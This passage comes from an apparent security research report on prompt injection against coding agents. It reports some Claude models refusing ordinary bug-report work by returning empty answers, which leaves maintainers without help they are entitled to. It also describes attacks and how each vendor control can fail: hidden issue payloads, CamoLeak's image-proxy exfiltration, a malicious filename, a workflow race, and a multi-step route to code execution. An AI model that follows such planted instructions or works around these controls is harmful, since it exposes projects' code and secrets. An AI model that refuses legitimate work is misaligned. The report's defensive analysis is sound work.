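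The Claude models often resisted by returning nothing. Opus gave no answer to more than half the items, which stopped the attack but also left the issue without a label or a fix. Removing the hidden text didn't always produce an answer, so something in the visible text must also have contributed to the empty responses. Terra answered every time without obeying the injection, but mentioned it in only three cases, so a maintainer would usually not learn about the attempted attack.

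Reco saw the same behavior in another Claude model, Fable 5, which returned an empty response in 61% of its attack tests. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 1%, although the two models earned nearly identical safety scores. An attacker might exploit this behavior by adding alarming text to someone else's useful bug report, so that the project's agent refuses to work on it. The census found no attacks in comments, but it covered few comments.

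### What the census and the replay leave out

The census counted only hidden text, so it would miss a visible payload like the one in Invariant's Pac-Man game or a false bug report of the kind SWExploit writes. The phrase search is the only hint about visible attacks. Excluding 116 false alarms, it found seven candidates in a month of GitHub activity, which suggests that crude visible attacks are rare too, though a careful attacker wouldn't use the stock phrases it looked for.

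The census also has a gap in comments, which came only from GH Archive. In August 2026, the archive held only about 2% as many issues as the researchers' own collection. It also lacks pull request descriptions after 9 October 2025, so the census covers very few of them from then until June 2026. A search like this one would almost certainly miss an attacker who edits an issue for a few seconds and then restores it, as Khan did.

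The census may have missed some payloads because its first filter was Luna, the one model that obeyed real payloads in the replay. The researchers marked the hidden text as data and told Luna never to follow it, but a payload that worked on Luna could still have made it report nothing.

The replay collected only one response per attack, so it can't rule out a low failure rate. A model that obeyed 2% of such payloads would still have about a 42% chance of passing all 43 tests. The replay also can't show how an attack with several steps would end. This makes the Kings_Herald result close to meaningless, because a coding agent would normally read the project's files before changing them, and the test stopped at the first response.

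Simulated tools add further uncertainty. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) compared three simulators with attacks on real build pipelines, and even the best one missed 10 of the 14 attacks that worked.

The payloads were also static. Their authors wrote them for whatever agent the project was using at the time, and nobody revised them after seeing any of the five models resist. Trail of Bits, by contrast, studied Copilot's prompt and tailored its payload to it.

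### Attackers who can try again

Model developers test for this more directly. They usually publish a system card with each new model, a report on its capabilities and safety tests. Some of these tests let an attacker try many times and adapt.

Adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8, according to a summary of the Fable 5 system card by the agency Digital Applied (2026). Attackers had 200 attempts at each scenario.

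How reassuring the 0.41% figure is depends on what it measures. If it is the share of scenarios that an attacker broke within 200 attempts, then even persistent attackers very rarely succeed against Fable 5. If it is the share of individual attempts that worked, an attacker would have about a 56% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts, assuming the attempts are independent.

Real attempts aren't independent, because attacks on some tasks fail however often the attacker tries. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, a single attack worked 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards. If attempts were independent, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, but the measured success rate over 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards lowered it to 57.1%.

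In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards. The later Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 did not get perfect scores on coding tests, but this probably reflects differences between the tests more than a decline in the models. The gap between coding and screen-use results is more informative, because some coding agents can also open a browser, and a coding score doesn't measure how well they resist attacks there.

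OpenAI's recent models have resisted direct attacks better than indirect ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Sol, tested in October, resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. A malicious issue from a stranger is an indirect attack, because the model reads it while working for someone else. About one in 35 indirect attacks worked, but that figure covers agents that handle outside content in general, not coding agents in particular. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) described the same pattern in the previous generation.

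The OpenAI and Anthropic percentages can't be used to rank the two companies' models, because a comparison would need the same tasks, number of attempts and safeguards.

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November and may be more or less resistant than the versions from June and October. A newer model isn't always more resistant. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, ranked between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on coding safety tests in Anthropic's system card. But the model also had the best result so far on an outside prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan.

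In July, an independent test showed that an adaptive attacker can still make a coding agent run untrusted code without asking. In *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*, veganmosfet (2026) asked the agent to summarise a repository that contained only a simple README, and the attack led it through several steps before it ran the code. In ten trials, the agent looked more closely and refused twice, and safety classifiers (separate models that check for dangerous content) reacted in four. The tester judged Fable 5 probably more robust than Opus 4.8.

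This attack used a repository instead of an issue, but in both cases the model receives the payload as a tool call result. A single-response test would miss this sort of attack because no one step has to look very harmful.

### Would the 2025 demonstrations still work?

Most of the original payloads would probably fail on the strongest models of late 2026, but nobody seems to have published a repeat test that would confirm this, even for the three demonstrations closest to a harmful change in a project: Duo's malicious package, Invariant's Pac-Man issue and the Trail of Bits backdoor.

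For attacks that vendors have blocked outside the model, such as Duo's image leak and Khan's workflow, a repeat would mostly test the patches.

The Pac-Man attack depended more on the model, which followed an odd, visible request. The current Claude models refused or ignored all 43 real payloads, some of them much more elaborate, so they would probably also resist Invariant's exact text. The replay didn't test whether they would resist a version refined against them.

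The Trail of Bits attack is harder to judge because its payload was more carefully designed than most of those Nakibly and Babo found. Copilot's prompt and models may have changed since August 2025, so a new payload might work even if the old one now fails.

Malicious requests that look like part of the job are the most likely to still work on current models. Tenet's fake error reports and SWEADV's misleading bug reports both often succeeded in tests published in 2026, but before Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out. Resistance to out-of-place commands may not help much against these attacks, because the agent has to take a bug report's claims seriously to fix the bug.

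A fair repeat would use the live product and give the attacker time to adjust the payload to the new model. It would also follow the agent to a finished pull request, then show that pull request to a reviewer who doesn't know about the attack.

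## Vendor controls, and the dispute over what counts as a flaw

GitHub and GitLab limit what an agent can do if it obeys a stranger's instructions, rather than relying only on the model to resist them. Vendors and researchers disagree about whether an agent obeying such instructions is a flaw the vendor should fix or a known risk that users accept when they give an agent a stranger's text.

### Controls on Copilot's cloud agent

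This table lists the standing controls described in GitHub's current documentation. The last column is based on GitHub's warnings, the published attacks and inferences from how each control works.

| Control | Step of an attack it interrupts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Only people with write access can instruct the agent | A stranger starts the agent | A maintainer assigns the stranger's issue |
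| A filter removes hidden text | The payload reaches the model | The filter misses some markup, or the payload is visible |
| The agent can access only one repository | It copies private data from another project | The attack needs only the assigned repository |
| It can push to only one branch, never the default | It commits malicious code to the official version | Someone merges the branch |
| It gets only the secrets added to its own environment | It steals the project's other credentials | It writes a workflow that uses them |
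| A firewall limits internet access | It downloads malware or sends out stolen data | The attacker uses an allowed host |
| Automatic checks look for vulnerable code | A weakness reaches the finished pull request | The code looks ordinary, or is in an outside package |
| A person must approve workflow runs | Malicious code runs with the project's secrets | The person doesn't read the code, or an administrator has turned approval off |
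| The person who requested the work can't supply a required approval | One person assigns an issue and merges the result alone | The project doesn't require approvals, or the second reviewer misses the problem |

GitHub describes the first control in two slightly different ways. It says in its application card that the agent responds only to people with write access, but it says in its bounty rules that anyone who can assign issues can assign the agent. The two statements agree only if everyone who can assign issues has write access.

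According to GitHub, the firewall's recommended list includes package registries for twelve programming languages and sources of operating system packages and containers. Many registries let anyone publish a package, so an attacker could put a malicious program on an allowed host.

The automatic checks include a review by Copilot code review, and the agent tries to fix any problems before it finishes. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) reported that such checks had prevented hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities since October 2025. Most of these were presumably the agent's own mistakes rather than the result of attacks. According to GitHub, administrators can turn these checks off, for instance to make Copilot work faster.

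Since September 2026, that reviewer can be Copilot if an administrator lets its approval count, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). This is off by default. If someone pushes new commits after Copilot approves, GitHub cancels the approval, as it would for a human reviewer.

Copilot code review reads a pull request's title and description along with the code, so an attacker could write a payload aimed at both the reviewer and the agent that writes the change. GitHub didn't say in the announcement whether Copilot can approve work by its own cloud agent. If it can, a maintainer could assign a stranger's issue and merge the result without a second person seeing it. Administrators can choose which files Copilot may approve, so a project could let it approve documentation but not workflows or lock files. GitHub still advises projects to use Copilot's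 reviews alongside human ones.

### Controls on GitLab's Duo Agent Platform

GitLab's flows run on isolated machines in its build system, its editor and command-line agents run on the developer's computer, and its agentic chat runs on GitLab's website. GitLab provides the controls, and most of the ways they can fail are inferred.

| Control | Where it applies | Step of an attack it interrupts | How it can fail |
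|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and network limits | Flows | The agent contacts the attacker's server | It posts the data on GitLab instead |
| Access to one top-level group of projects | Flows | It changes or reads private projects elsewhere | The target is in the same group |
| A person's approval | Chat, for writing to GitLab; editor and command-line agents, also for terminal commands | It posts data or runs a harmful command | The person doesn't notice the problem |
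| Limits on tools | Everywhere | It does something the task doesn't need | The attack uses a tool the task does need |
| Limits on files and projects | Everywhere | It reads protected material | The secret is in a file it may read |
| Removal of secrets | Flows, editor and command-line agents | A credential reaches the model | The scanner doesn't recognise the credential |
| Cleaning of tool results | Everywhere | Disguised instructions reach the model | The payload looks like ordinary text |
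| Detection of prompt injection | Everywhere | The model acts on a payload | The detector misses it, or only logs it |

The detector comes from the security company HiddenLayer. On GitLab.com, it logs suspected attacks by default, which may help somebody investigate them afterwards, but it doesn't block them. A group's owner can turn blocking on, or turn the scan off so that no text goes to an outside company.

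GitLab says its limits on flows break the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted text and a way to act on them. It says the other two modes have all three elements unless someone restricts their tools, and that their security depends mainly on human approval.

One of GitLab's own examples casts doubt on its claim about flows. In it, an attacker hides instructions in a public merge request, and a developer assigns a review agent to it. The agent reads an access token from the build environment and posts it in a review comment. Blocking outside servers doesn't prevent this, because a review agent must be able to post comments on GitLab.

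GitLab suggests splitting such an agent into one that reads the merge request and prepares a review but can't post anything, and another that posts the review but can't read the merge request. In GitLab's sample setup, the first agent also has no tool for running commands, so it couldn't retrieve the token the way the example describes.

Separating the agents is an improvement, but GitLab goes too far when it says that this keeps malicious instructions from spreading. The first agent can still read the project's files. If it obeys a payload, it could copy a confidential file into its review, which the second agent could then post. The first agent could also call a harmful change safe. GitLab's sample prompt for the second agent has a space for details of the merge request, which could bring the attacker's text back in.

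Duo's prompts also have a simpler safeguard. According to GitLab's *Prompt guardrails*, tags around code help the model treat it as material to examine rather than as instructions. Copilot's prompt also used tags when Trail of Bits attacked it, but Copilot treated tags typed by the attacker as genuine.

### How the companies classify prompt injection

According to Khan, GitHub holds that prompt injection alone isn't a vulnerability, which is consistent with its bounty rules.

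GitHub's undated post *Raising the bar* lists prompt injection through content "the user chose to feed to an AI tool" as the user's responsibility. It says users should review content before interacting with it, and gives a malicious issue as an example of content they may encounter. When an attack requires the victim to engage with such content, GitHub considers the security boundary to be "the user's decision to trust that content".

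Khan largely agrees, although he attacked Copilot himself. He calls prompt injection a weakness rather than a vulnerability, and says people must check the prompts they send to agents.

GitLab's position is less clear from the Duo case. Legit Security wrote that GitLab had acknowledged the injection as a security issue, while Techzine reported the opposite. GitLab's vulnerability records, which use public identifiers called CVE numbers, show that it does sometimes treat prompt injection as a flaw.

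The vulnerability database GCVE lists a GitLab flaw, rated 6.4 out of 10, that let an attacker use prompt injection to steal the contents of a private issue. GitLab also gave a CVE number to the flaw that leaked confidential titles through Duo's reviews, and classified it as command injection, an established category for programs that treat an attacker's text as part of a command. In 2026, GitLab listed another prompt injection flaw in Duo's code reviews.

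But GitLab's bounty rules are now close to GitHub's. In January, GitLab (2026) announced that "standalone prompt injection" was out of scope, though a report may qualify if the injection leads to harm beyond its security boundary. The two leaks of confidential issues would meet that condition.

A company can also fix a problem that its bounty rules exclude. In July 2025, GitLab (2025) described working with the security company Persistent Security on an industry-wide prompt injection problem. GitLab added protections before releasing the Duo Agent Platform as a public beta.

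### A malicious file name in a trusted folder

*Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, by the security company Tenable, describes an attack that the vendor declined to fix. In 2025, Tenable found that Copilot Chat in VS Code included the names of a project's files in its prompt. The researchers used a long file name to ask AI assistants to open the file and follow its contents. The file contained a request to run a set-up script, which sent information from the computer to an outside website.

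The victim had to open the folder in VS Code and send Copilot any message, even a greeting. The attack didn't work every time, and some actions needed the victim's approval. Tenable also tried a version without the script. It required fewer malicious files in the project but more approvals from the victim.

Tenable first contacted GitHub, which insisted on receiving the report through HackerOne. Tenable couldn't use that platform, and in August it found that the extension's security policy directed reports to Microsoft. On 3 October, Microsoft replied that the behaviour wasn't a vulnerability because it matched the design of Workspace Trust. Tenable repeated the attack successfully on 20 October.

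Workspace Trust lets a user open an unfamiliar folder in a restricted mode. According to GitHub, this mode stops tasks from running automatically and disables some extensions, including Copilot Chat. Microsoft's position is reasonable for the script, because someone who trusts a folder accepts that its code may run, and the strange file name was visible.

However, a developer who wanted Copilot's help judging an unfamiliar project had to trust the project first. Workspace Trust also offers less protection against a malicious issue, because the issue isn't in the folder. A developer can trust every file in a project and still ask Copilot about a stranger's bug report.

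### Who is responsible for text the user can't see?

The best argument for the vendors is that nobody knows how to fix prompt injection completely. No known filter reliably separates instructions from data. If every successful injection counted as a vulnerability, any product that lets a model read strangers' text would have one permanently. On this view, vendors should spend their time and bounties on limits that software can enforce, such as restricting which repositories an agent can access.

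GitHub also has a practical reason to be strict. It reported a sharp rise in submissions that show no real security impact, and paying for every new way to mislead Copilot would probably bring in many more.

The best argument against the vendors is that users can't check text they can't see. GitHub expects people to review what they give an agent, but its bounty rules list "invisible" prompt injection among the techniques that earn no bounty by themselves. In *Ineligible submissions*, GitHub also treats invisible characters that mislead other users as a low risk. This is hard to reconcile with GitHub's principle that an agent should receive only text its user can see.

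People who give an issue to an AI tool don't necessarily trust the issue. They may ask for a summary because they haven't yet decided whether the report is genuine. In its 2025 security principles, GitHub recognised that it can be unclear who has instructed Copilot when one person assigns it an issue that another wrote. Naming the person who started the task as co-author makes the work easier to trace, but that person may never have seen the instruction that caused the harm.

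The two arguments are compatible if hidden and visible payloads are judged differently. A vendor can't guarantee that a model will ignore a visible request, but it has much more control over whether the agent receives text that the page doesn't show. If a hidden payload gets past the filter, it would be fair to call that a flaw in the filter, whatever the model does next. A visible payload would be evidence of a flaw only if it made the agent bypass some other limit.

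GitHub's rules may already allow rewards for getting past the hidden-text filter, because they cover unauthorised actions that bypass enforced safety controls, and GitHub lists the filter among the cloud agent's protections. The researcher would still have to show a concrete security impact, so getting a hidden sentence to the model probably wouldn't be enough.

### Why researchers combine an injection with another bug

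These rules give researchers a reason to look for a conventional bug that turns a misleading instruction into a clear security failure. Khan explains that an attack is much more severe when nobody could check the text than when most people wouldn't. He put his payload in a link, where most maintainers wouldn't have looked, and added it only after the maintainer had read the issue, which made checking impossible.

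| Attack | What made it more than an injection | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Khan's malicious workflow | A race and a gap in workflow approval | Fix and bounty |
| CamoLeak | A way around the browser's image restrictions | Fix |
| Hidden comments in Duo reviews | A leak from confidential issues | Fix and CVE number |
| GitHub's tests of Copilot in VS Code | Sensitive actions without confirmation | Fixes |
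| Tenable's file name | Nothing, in Microsoft's view | No fix |

Mayraz's CamoLeak attack was more serious than either of the two techniques it combined. It stole private data by misleading Copilot and using GitHub's image proxy, Camo, to send requests to outside servers. GitHub doesn't pay for reports of misleading Copilot alone, and it doesn't consider the ability to send requests through Camo a security risk.

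Scoring a flaw's severity, assigning it a CVE number and paying a bounty for it are separate decisions. BeyondMachines' *CamoLeak GitHub Copilot vulnerability enabled silent theft of private source code* lists the flaw as "CVE-2025-CamoLeak", which can't be a real CVE number because those end in digits. Legit Security, not GitHub, gave the flaw its high severity score.

GitLab may also issue more CVE numbers because many customers run GitLab on their own servers and need to know when to update. When GitLab announced the fix for Duo's reviews, it urged those customers to upgrade; GitLab.com was already running the new version. GitHub can change Copilot Chat on its website without asking users to install anything.

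The bounty rules may also have influenced which attacks researchers publish. A stolen secret is clear evidence of a security failure, whereas GitHub doesn't pay for a report that Copilot proposed insecure code. This might help explain why several attacks on editor agents ended with a stolen token rather than a malicious commit. A misleading bug report of the kind SWEADV tests could therefore threaten a project's code without qualifying for a reward.

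### How GitHub restricts Dependabot

GitHub takes a different approach with Dependabot, its bot for updating packages. GitHub assumes Dependabot's update jobs will run untrusted code, so it runs them in a sandbox. It considers this a vulnerability only if the code escapes and reaches private network resources or other users' data.

Workflows triggered by a Dependabot pull request are also restricted to a read-only token and a separate set of secrets, so a malicious new package can steal little when the project tests it.

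GitHub restricts Copilot's cloud agent in a similar way while the agent works. The main difference comes when workflows test the agent's code. A person has to approve the run, as with an outside contributor, but after approval, a workflow on Copilot's branch can have far more access than one that tests an outsider's fork or a Dependabot update.

The protection for Copilot depends on someone noticing malicious code before approving the run. With Dependabot, someone can approve malicious code by mistake without exposing the project's normal secrets.

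GitHub could give Copilot's workflows the same restricted permissions as Dependabot's, even after approval. This would probably have prevented the theft in Khan's original attack, because the malicious linter would have found neither the project's normal secrets nor a token that could change the repository. But some tests need those secrets, for instance to connect to a private service, so developers would have to provide separate test credentials or run those tests after a closer review.

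Restricted permissions protect a project only until somebody merges the change. They wouldn't have stopped the Trail of Bits backdoor, and a harmful package update from Dependabot could get into a project in the same way.
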